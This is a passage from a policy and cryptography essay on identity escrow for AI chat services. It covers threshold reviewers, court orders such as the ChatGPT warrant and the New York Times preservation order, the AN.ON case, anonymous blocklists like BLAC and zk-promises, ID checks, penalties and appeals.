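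In the small group used earlier, one request had *r* = 4 and *E₁* = 16. To answer, the software picks another random number, say 6, and computes 2⁶, which is 18 modulo 23. It hashes 18 together with the statement to get a challenge, say 3, and sends the challenge and the response 6 − 3 × 4 = −6, or 5 modulo 11. The reviewers compute 2⁵ × 16³, which is also 18 modulo 23, and confirm that hashing 18 with the statement gives 3. They now know that the statement came from the sender of the request, but not who that is. The software has to store *r* until the time for a reply ends. This is a risk because anyone who copies *r* can decrypt the identity.

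A customer's reply would help most when it adds facts. A security student could attach the exercise that prompted a question about break-ins, and a novelist could send the chapter. A reply would help less with threats. "I was joking" or "it's my diary" may be true, but a person who meant the threat could say the same. Many customers will miss the notice, so reviewers shouldn't treat silence as an admission.

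Notice would also warn a real offender, who might destroy evidence or act sooner, so for threats to life the panel would have to decide without hearing from the customer. An advocate could argue the customer's side instead. The advocate would see everything the reviewers see, hold no share of the key, and look for the most plausible innocent explanation. For example, the advocate could point out that a threat quotes a song, or that the provider has left out the start of the conversation. In an emergency the advocate might have only twenty minutes, but the five reviewers, who have all read the same alarming message, would hear at least one argument for the customer's side before they vote.

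## Limiting what courts and governments can force open

A quorum protects customers only while its members are free to refuse. A judge can order reviewers to use their key shares and punish those who won't, so a panel that would have voted no may decrypt the identity anyway. How much this exposes depends on whether the order is to identify who sent a particular prompt, to produce every prompt a particular person sent, or to change the provider's system so that it can identify people in future.

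### Who sent this prompt?

In 2025, US investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material. He told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the resulting warrant, which required OpenAI to find the account behind those exchanges and hand over names, addresses, payment data and other conversations. The prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, but investigators identified the suspect from his forum chats, according to heise online's *Precedent*.

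Under an escrow scheme, OpenAI could have searched its logs for the same exchanges but found only encrypted identities. Investigators would have needed a second order, against the reviewers. If three of the five reviewers lived in the United States, one judge might be able to order all three to decrypt. The second order would still give several more organisations a chance to object, which matters most when a warrant is too broad.

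Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly narrow because it described exchanges that almost certainly belonged to one account. She is more worried about "reverse prompt warrants", which cover everyone who typed particular text. A warrant for everyone who searched for a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier. If reviewers received 300 encrypted identities under one warrant, they could ask the judge to narrow it before they named anyone.

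In the United States, the law protects prompts better than names. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and replies are the contents of electronic communications, for which the government needs a warrant. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant for content but accepts a subpoena for other account data. Some agencies can issue subpoenas without asking a judge. EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that the immigration agency ICE sent nearly 500 such subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020, and had to withdraw others after users or companies objected. An agency that already has a prompt, perhaps from a seized phone, could try to get the sender's name the same way. Reviewers should therefore contest any demand for a name made without a judge's approval.

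The Supreme Court strengthened the protection of some records in June 2026 by holding in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location data from Google, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. But it left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case, which police used to look for people who had been at a particular place, was valid. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted that it would not settle the matter for AI prompts.

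### Everything this person wrote

Pfefferkorn notes that the FBI has used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. An ordinary provider can answer such a warrant by looking up the account. If requests are unlinkable, an escrow provider can't tell which ones came from Maria Lopez, but the reviewers can find out by running the yes-or-no check described earlier on every stored request.

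A provider that handles 10 million requests a day and keeps them for 30 days would have 300 million to check. At about a millisecond each, checking them all would take each reviewer's computer three and a half days, so the amount of computation gives Maria no real protection.

Limiting the number of checks would help. Each reviewer's share could be kept in a tamper-resistant device that never releases it and answers at most 200 queries a day. Checking 300 million requests would then take more than 4,000 years. The provider could still check the 200 prompts that most resemble Maria's earlier writing, so the limit works best if the provider has deleted her old named chats.

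### When nobody asks for a name

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered even chats that users had deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had never stored their data.

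OpenAI's duty to keep new output ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep saving output for accounts associated with listed website domains.

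The Times also wanted to read the conversations. It first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The news plaintiffs later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then tried to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works, but a magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million.

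A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The court found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users enough privacy, and noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI complied. In March the magistrate judge ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news outlets asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding datasets and logs, ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported. The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

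Escrow would not have kept these conversations from the plaintiffs, who could study how ChatGPT used news articles without knowing who had asked about them. The reviewers would therefore have had no request to vote on. Escrow might have weakened OpenAI's objection, since the court treated the removal of names as a reason to allow production. A provider that advertises its logs as nameless will find it harder to argue that they are too private to hand over, even though the text may still identify its writers.

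### Orders to change the system

German police got a change of this kind in 2003. AN.ON was a free service that hid its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through a chain of servers. It kept no record of who visited which sites, so it had nothing to give police investigating a child pornography case. An officer then asked whether it could identify a user in future.

*Report on the Criminal Justice Process against "AN.ON"* (Bäumler, Federrath and Golembiewski, 2003) describes how the project then decided to obey court orders in individual cases and added a logging function to its software. When an order came, it covered an address that AN.ON's users shared, so following its wording would have meant monitoring all of them. The project instead logged only visits to the address in the police's cover letter. It also appealed because the order relied on a law about existing records,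 but the appeal didn't suspend the order.

A higher court in Frankfurt suspended the order on 11 July, but its decision didn't reach the project until 26 August because of what the court called a "technical mistake". Between those dates, the software logged one visit. The project switched off the function and refused to hand over the record, so police obtained a search order and went to the home of the institute's director on a Saturday. EDRi, a European digital-rights network, reported that the police threatened to confiscate the service's hardware. The project gave them the record under protest.

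On 15 September the court ruled in AN.ON's favour on the original order, but police already had the record. The project's complaint about the seizure was still pending later that month, according to EDRi's *Legal victory for German anonymiser AN.ON* (2003). Reviewers could likewise win an appeal against an order after decrypting the name, when investigators would already know it. An escrow scheme should have lawyers ready to ask for an order to be suspended on the day it arrives.

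AN.ON was designed to divide trust among several servers, but most users relied on a default chain that the Technical University of Dresden ran alone. An escrow scheme would have the same weakness if one firm hosted all the reviewers' computers.

Users discovered the logging because AN.ON published its source code. The project had not disclosed the logging because it was generally not allowed to discuss ongoing investigations. Bäumler and colleagues later called that silence a mistake.

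Published code might not expose a subtler change. Cloudflare, Google and Apple support Privacy Pass, a standard for one-time anonymous tokens. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski's 2026 paper *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* showed that a user's device can hide identifying information in the random values it uses to make a token. In a simplified version, a modified app masks the customer's identity with a secret pad, much as Cerberus does, and sends the result in place of random bits, so that only someone with the pad can tell the difference.

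All three main versions of Privacy Pass allow a hidden channel like this. An auditor can't detect it even with every private key used in the protocol, including the issuer's. An app could also tamper with the random number *r* behind an escrowed identity, so auditors have to examine the software on the customer's device as well as the provider's servers. Even open app code may not reveal the tampering if the cryptography runs inside a sealed chip or the phone's operating system has been altered.

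For one version, Kutyłowski and Sobolewski propose a separate watchdog program that destroys the hidden message by randomising the values again before they leave the device. But the device and issuer can shut the watchdog out by communicating over a secure channel, and in some constructions any change that removes the message also invalidates the token.

The same technique could serve as an escrow. A committee could hold shares of the key to the hidden channel and identify abusers without any change to the Privacy Pass standard. If the operators disclosed the escrow, users could decide whether to accept it. A government could also order an app maker to add the channel secretly, with a key that only the government holds.

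### Does escrow make everyone less safe?

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) makes the best-known case against guaranteeing governments access to encrypted data. Good systems delete keys soon after use, so that someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Guaranteed access means keeping a way to decrypt those messages, and the stored keys become a target for criminals and foreign spies. It also makes systems more complex, which creates more places for security flaws. And if a service has users in fifty countries, it isn't clear whose police should have access.

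Defenders of identity escrow can argue that it exposes less than content escrow, a distinction Kilian and Petrank drew in 1997. A thief who steals the reviewers' key can decrypt names but learns nothing about what those people wrote. This argument works well for encrypted chat, where messages are scattered across recipients' phones, and it also works for an AI service that processes prompts in an enclave and erases them.

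The reply fails if the provider keeps readable prompts. Someone who obtained both the logs and the reviewers' key could link all 300 million requests in the earlier example to names, which would be as bad as a content escrow. If the provider instead kept only flagged requests, each for 90 days, the logs would hold about 900,000 requests, or about 16,000 with the second detector. Even then, the objections about complexity and foreign governments would remain.

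Abelson and colleagues were defending systems that outsiders could not read. Their objection has less force for most AI providers, which can already connect prompts with accounts. But for users of an anonymous service such as the Open Anonymity Project's, escrow would create the kind of access that Abelson and colleagues warned about.

### Reviewers in several countries

In 2016 the cryptographer David Chaum planned to divide the power to identify users among nine administrators, each running a server in a different country. His messaging system, PrivaTegrity, was to use the protocol described in *cMix* (Chaum, Das and colleagues, 2016). If all nine administrators cooperated, they could identify anyone doing something "generally recognized as evil". According to SecurityWeek, they would also decide what counted as evil.

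Critics immediately attacked the plan. Techdirt's *Pioneer In Internet Anonymity Hands FBI A Huge Gift* objected that a spy agency would need to break into only nine servers, and pointed out that the prototype ran entirely on Amazon's cloud. Isaacson (2016), in *Chaum Fathers Bastard Child To RubberHose ... PrivaTegrity cMix*, thought PrivaTegrity's backdoor was considerably worse than the risk of someone capturing the directory servers of Tor, a widely used anonymity network. That attacker could expose new connections but would leave evidence.

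bford.info's *Backdoors, Trusted Servers, and Deanonymization* (2016), by the computer scientist Bryan Ford, is more sympathetic to the design. Practical anonymity systems generally fail if all their trusted servers collude, so PrivaTegrity was not unusual in that respect. Ford was more concerned about who would choose and fund the nine. A government might threaten to block their service unless they identified people it called terrorists and the rest of the world called dissidents.

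PrivaTegrity was still an early test version when the criticism began. Chaum later promoted a different venture, a payment and messaging system called Elixxir, according to cryptonewz. We can therefore only guess whether nine administrators would have withstood a determined government.

Requiring all nine to cooperate makes a forced reveal very difficult, but it also lets any one country prevent every reveal by forbidding its administrator to take part. A smaller quorum can balance these risks. The table shows how many governments would have to act together to force or prevent a reveal, assuming each controls only the reviewers in its own country.

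| Quorum and location of reviewers | Governments needed to force a reveal | Governments needed to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, all in one country | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5, split 3–1–1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5, split 2–2–1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5, each in a different country | 3 | 3 |
| 9 of 9, each in a different country | 9 | 1 |

A government can often put pressure on reviewers abroad, since it may have power over a reviewer's parent company, cloud host or main funder, and it can ask another government for help. Spreading reviewers across countries works best when those countries disagree about what is a crime. Courts in three countries might all order a reveal in a child abuse case, but at least one would probably refuse to help identify a protest organiser.

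### Deleting what an order could reach

Location warrants had grown to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, Pfefferkorn writes. Google eventually stopped complying with them by changing how it stored location data. An escrow provider could do something similar by deleting encrypted identities on a fixed schedule. But a preservation order can suspend the schedule, as happened to OpenAI, and deletion doesn't remove copies that someone has already taken.

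Destroying the reviewers' old keys protects against both. On the schedule suggested earlier, no order can reveal who sent a request that is more than about four months old, even if somebody has kept a copy of the log. A reveal needs three reviewers' shares, and with the reviewers split 2–2–1 across three countries, a court in one country could make at most two of them preserve theirs.

The schedule for destroying key shares must be in place before anyone asks for the data, because a reviewer who destroys a share after receiving an order may be destroying evidence. A court could also demand a reveal before the shares are due to be destroyed. Destroying keys does not hide the prompts, so the provider must delete those separately.

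### A public log of reveals

The devices that hold the reviewers' shares could also require a matching entry in a public log before decrypting anything. An entry might give the date, a hash of the encrypted identity, and whether the reviewers voted for the reveal or a court ordered it. The log would make mass searches hard to hide, because checking 300 million requests would add 300 million entries, but it wouldn't stop a lawful order.

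If the entry also included *E₁*, the customer's software would recognise it. The customer could then challenge the order in court, as some targets of ICE subpoenas have done, ideally through a lawyer who doesn't disclose the customer's name.

Courts sometimes forbid such notice. AN.ON's operators wanted to tell the public when logging was active, but weren't sure this was legal. An escrow scheme could publish only a running total at first and add the details when a secrecy order expires. A judge has less reason to suppress a total, since it identifies nobody. Suppressing even the total would require altering the devices, which auditors who inspect them regularly might notice.

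### Reports the law requires

Reviewers can't vote on whether to file a report that the law requires. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they learn of it. It doesn't require them to search for it, and it lets them decide which details about the user to include. A provider could therefore file a report at once with the encrypted identity attached, and investigators could take a court order to the reviewers.

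That could delay the identification of someone who is abusing a child. The provider could instead ask the reviewers for a reveal every time it files a report. At the rate OpenAI reported in the first half of 2025, that would be about 415 cases a day. If five reviewers each spent five minutes on every case, they would need about 22 full-time staff between them. Possessing the images is a crime in many countries, so the reviewers would also need legal permission to look at them.

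A separate key that automatically opened the identity whenever a provider filed a mandatory report would have to cover every request, like the emergency key considered earlier. Whoever held it could therefore identify any customer without a vote. If a legislature required a name in every report, the scheme would need either such a key or reviewers who approved every case. The legislature could later extend the requirement to other offences.

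## Acting on a reveal, and penalties that need no name

A successful vote gives the reviewers *P*, and the provider's register links *P* to an account. That account may not belong to the offender, who could have paid with a stolen card, hijacked a company's API key or bought access from a reseller. A provider should therefore decide what it wants from a reveal before asking for one, because it can impose most penalties without learning a name.

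### What a revealed account is worth

Reviewers learn almost nothing from a throwaway email address. A stolen card leads them to the card's owner, and a hijacked key leads them to the business it was taken from. An ordinary provider can sometimes spot a theft because requests start arriving from an unfamiliar internet address, but customers of an escrow service hide their addresses, so the provider loses that clue. Police who receive a revealed name should treat the account holder as a possible victim until they have ruled out theft.

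Relays, which resell access to other companies' models, put another business between the provider and the offender. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. People use relays because they are cheaper, accept more convenient payment methods, or work in regions where the official service doesn't. A relay decrypts each prompt before forwarding it, so it can read, store or change the text. If it sends requests through its own account, a reveal identifies only the relay, as with the tutoring company's app.

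A prompt sent through a relay is also weaker evidence. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether these relays had added hidden text or inflated the count. If the relays added text, reviewers could judge a customer by instructions the customer never saw. The sample wasn't random, and it left out relays that accept only cryptocurrency, which probably know even less about their customers.

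A provider could require each of a relay's customers to register and sign their own requests. But people who use relays because the provider doesn't support their region couldn't register, and a dishonest relay could sign all the requests with accounts it had opened under borrowed names.

Offenders can also open more accounts themselves. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, according to O'Leary. The company already had a system for spotting repeat violators, which it has promised to strengthen. A reveal could likewise give the provider a name to search for in its register, provided the offender used matching details for both accounts. Antipov (2026), in *Цифровое досье вместо паспорта. Как Claude может вычислять россиян*, reports that Anthropic can link new accounts to ones it has blocked, but an escrow provider would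 have only registration details to compare.

### What identity checks add

A photo ID makes a reveal more likely to lead to a real person and a second account harder to get. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. OpenAI's April 2025 rule let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI now has a stricter limit of one account or organisation per person, and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. A banned customer would then need somebody else's document or a relay.

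These checks exclude people without a current physical photo ID. Both companies reject scans and the digital licences that some governments issue for phones. OpenAI also rejects documents from countries it doesn't support, and its staff can't override a failed check. OpenAI makes no exceptions for users it asks to prove their identity, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

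Passing the check may not be enough to keep an account either. Several people said they lost access to Claude after submitting Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers the service. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality alone caused the suspensions, and Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Russian citizens. Since 12 November, Anthropic's policy has tied eligibility to a user's location and a company's ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Some users said they lost their accounts after showing Chinese passports, while others kept theirs.

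Identity checks also create a new store of sensitive documents. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images and will disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. The US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating identity data with such vendors, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Someone who stole an escrow provider's documents would learn who its customers were, but not what each had written.

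Anthropic's age checks are less intrusive. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked a user's age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. An escrow provider could ask a checker to keep just a keyed hash of each person's name and date of birth, so that the provider could refuse a second registration. That would make bans more effective, but a reveal would produce a hash instead of a name. The provider would also wrongly turn away people who share a name and date of birth with an existing customer.

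### Blocklists for people nobody can identify

Cryptographers have worked out how to ban someone without learning who they are. *BLAC*, by Tsang, Au and colleagues, describes an early system. For every visit, the customer's software uses the secret *u* to compute a tag *t = Bᵘ*, much like the daily pseudonym described earlier, except that *B* comes from a new random number and the site's name instead of the date. The software sends the site both the tag and the random number. If the site later objects to something the customer did, it adds both to a public blocklist. From then on, everyone who wants access must prove in zero knowledge that none of the entries is theirs.

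In the small group used earlier, suppose the list contains an entry with *B* = 9 and *t* = 8. A customer whose secret is 3 computes 9³ = 729, which is 16 modulo 23. Since 16 isn't 8, the entry belongs to someone else, and the software proves this without disclosing 3 or 16. A customer whose secret is 5 computes 9⁵, which is 8 modulo 23, so the software can't produce the proof. The site learns only that some blocked person failed to get in. It can also choose to block only people with several entries on the list, for example three.

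BLAC slows down as the list grows. On a dual-core desktop, the server took 0.06 seconds to check a visitor against an empty list and 0.46 seconds against 400 entries. With 1.45 million entries, the number of accounts Anthropic banned in half a year, each check would take about 24 minutes and require nearly 400 megabytes of data. Faster computers would shorten the check, but not enough for a chatbot.

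Tsang and colleagues later designed PEREA, in which customers prove only that their most recent visits aren't on the list. Moderators have to judge each visit before it drops out of this window of recent visits, or the offender escapes. Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *zk-promises* that the window has to be small to keep the proofs fast. A site must therefore either severely limit everyone's use or halt the service while moderators catch up.

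### How zk-promises makes a customer accept a penalty

Shih and colleagues have the customer's device keep the account record, including its reputation score, any ban and recent use. A public bulletin board stores a commitment to each version of the record, which fixes its contents without disclosing them. On an AI service, the scheme would work as follows:

1. For each request, the device adds a new random-looking ticket to its record and posts a commitment to the updated version.
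2. It proves in zero knowledge that it updated a genuine record correctly, that the customer isn't banned or over the limit, and that it has recently checked all its open tickets. It also discloses the old version's serial number, so nobody can use that version again.
3. The provider checks the proof, answers the request and stores the ticket with it.
4. If the provider later judges the request abusive, it posts the ticket on the board with an encrypted penalty, such as a ban or three points off the customer's reputation.
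5. The device looks up its open tickets on the board. It must apply any penalty it finds and prove that it did so, or prove that there was none.
6. Once the provider requires a newer check, the device can't make another request until it has gone through the whole list.

A customer who ignores the board can't produce the proof in step 2. Restoring a backup from before the penalty also fails, because the provider has already seen the backup's serial number. Each ticket is a disguised version of the provider's public key, so only the provider can sign a penalty for it.

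Shih and colleagues suggest requiring a check within the past 24 hours, which would let a banned customer keep using the service for up to a day. A provider could require a check before every request, but the customer's device would have to do more work.

The provider needs little computing power. Its server verifies a proof in 2.8 milliseconds, and one desktop computer handled 268 requests a second, more than the average of 116 a second that ten million requests a day would produce. The customer's device takes about a third of a second to prove that it may make a request. Checking open tickets in a batch adds roughly another third of a second per ticket.

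The customer's computing time depends mainly on how long tickets stay open. Someone who sends ten requests a day would need three or four seconds of computation a day to check tickets that expire after 24 hours. If the provider wanted 30 days to discover misuse, the daily check would cover 300 tickets and take about 100 seconds. With the same 30-day window, an AI agent that made 1,000 requests a day would need almost three hours of computation a day. Using one ticket per conversation would reduce this time, and the provider can usually link the requests in a conversation anyway.

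Longer expiry periods also increase the risk from a seized phone. The phone's open tickets match tickets in the provider's logs, so police with access to both could link the phone to every request whose ticket hadn't expired. Shih and colleagues say this may make anonymous reputation systems unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses.

Only one version of a record is valid at a time, so a customer's phone and laptop would have to share it, and agents working in parallel would have to take turns. But the same rule helps the owner detect theft, because if a thief copies a record and uses it first, the owner's copy stops working. The owner could then give the provider an open ticket from before the theft. The thief's copy also contains that ticket, so any ban the provider posted to it would apply to the thief's copy.

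A dishonest provider could use bans to identify someone. It could show one customer a board on which everyone else is free to continue, and show the others a board that bans them. Any request it then received would come from that customer. Devices can prevent this by comparing fingerprints of the board. Shroyer's *Wispy* applies zk-promises to group chats on Signal and warns that a moderator could also actually ban honest members until few suspects remain. That would be conspicuous on a service with millions of customers, but easier on a restricted biology service with forty.

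The prototype isn't ready for customers. According to a notice included with its code, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), it is only for performance testing and is full of security vulnerabilities.

### What stops a customer from starting afresh

Neither system's cryptography prevents a banned customer from registering again. Tsang and colleagues assume that each person gets only one credential, and don't try to stop people from posing as several. They suggest giving customers who say they have lost a credential a temporary one that lets the service link their visits to each other for a while, which makes a false claim of loss less attractive.

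Shih and colleagues suggest either checking identities at registration or strictly limiting what new accounts can do. In their example, an account with an established reputation gets ten edits a day and a newcomer gets one. A limit of one request a day would have held Alibaba's 25,000 accounts to about 1.1 million exchanges in 45 days, instead of 28.8 million, but it would drive away most honest newcomers. A deposit that the provider can burn after serious misuse would be less annoying for people who can afford it, and would make it expensive to open thousands of accounts.

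### Choosing a penalty

A provider could use both systems, attaching a ticket and an escrowed identity to every request. It could then post ordinary penalties itself and ask the reviewers only when it needs a name.

| Purpose | Is the customer's name needed? | Does escrow help? | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop this request | No | No | The detector's version and verdict, for measuring errors |
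| Slow the account | No | No, a ticket or daily counter is enough | The ticket and the reason, until the restriction ends |
| Ban the customer | No, if each person can register only once | Only for finding the person's other accounts | The ticket and the signed conversation, until the time for an appeal ends |
| Warn a victim | Usually not, but the victim's name is | Only if the customer's identity leads to the victim | The passages that identify the victim, and a record of the warning |
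| Support a prosecution | Yes | Yes, if the account leads to the right person | The signed conversation with replies, the encrypted identity and its proof, the register entry, and records of the vote and decryption |

Automatic flags are good enough for slowing an account but not for banning a customer. If a provider bans anyone who collects three flags, and 0.1% of innocent requests are falsely flagged, someone who sends ten innocent requests a day has about a 71% chance of being banned within a year. If flags lapse after 30 days, that person has only about a 0.4% chance of having three at any given moment. But a security researcher whose 20 daily questions each have a 6.7% chance of a false flag would still reach three within a few days. A person should therefore read the conversation before the provider bans anyone.

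A ban can also be partial. In Shroyer's design, a banned member loses only the ability to post anonymously and can still write under their own name. An AI provider could similarly move a customer to its ordinary service, where it can watch the account more closely.

A provider can often warn a victim without a reveal because the prompts identify the target. Someone who asks for a phishing email to an accountant has probably typed the accountant's name and employer. If the customer writes only "my wife", the provider may need the customer's name to find her. That reveal should go to people trained to contact her safely, since a careless warning could reach her husband first.

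### Correcting mistakes

A customer who receives an anonymous ban can appeal anonymously. Their software can identify the ticket that brought the penalty and prove that it is theirs, so they can explain the request without giving a name. Anthropic, by contrast, currently asks customers who think it banned them wrongly to submit a form with their account details. It introduced its July 2026 ID and selfie checks as part of an appeals process for flagged accounts, according to SC Media. An escrow provider that demanded the same documents would force customers to identify themselves to contest an anonymous ban.

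Lifting a ban is easy in BLAC, because the site deletes the entry. It is harder in the example in *zk-promises*, where a ban sets the customer's reputation to minus infinity, so adding points later has no effect. The device also discards the ticket once it has applied the penalty. The framework does allow temporary bans. A designer could also create a second ticket with each request, reserved for reversing a penalty and valid until the appeal period ends.

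A wrongful reveal is harder to correct, because the recipients will still know the name. The customer should at least learn promptly which request led to the reveal, what evidence the reviewers saw and who received the name. The New Zealand subscriber complained of "No explanation, no warning, just suspended." Someone who did not vote on the reveal should hear the appeal. The evidence has to be stored until the appeal, preferably encrypted so that the provider can't keep reading it.

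If the appeal succeeds, the provider should restore the account and any lost credit, and everyone who received the name should delete it. Police should get a written retraction, because they may have opened a file or told another agency. The provider should also delete the revealed conversation, which it could otherwise use to recognise the customer's other prompts.

The provider should also compensate innocent people who lose their anonymity. With the two panels described earlier, there would be about 110 of them a year. Paying each $10,000 would cost $1.1 million a year and give the provider a reason not to send weak cases to the reviewers.

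Compensation wouldn't help much if the reveal put someone in danger. If police phoned Maria Lopez's home about her question, her husband might find out that she planned to leave him. Even a letter telling her about the mistake could expose her, so the provider should let customers choose in advance how it may contact them.
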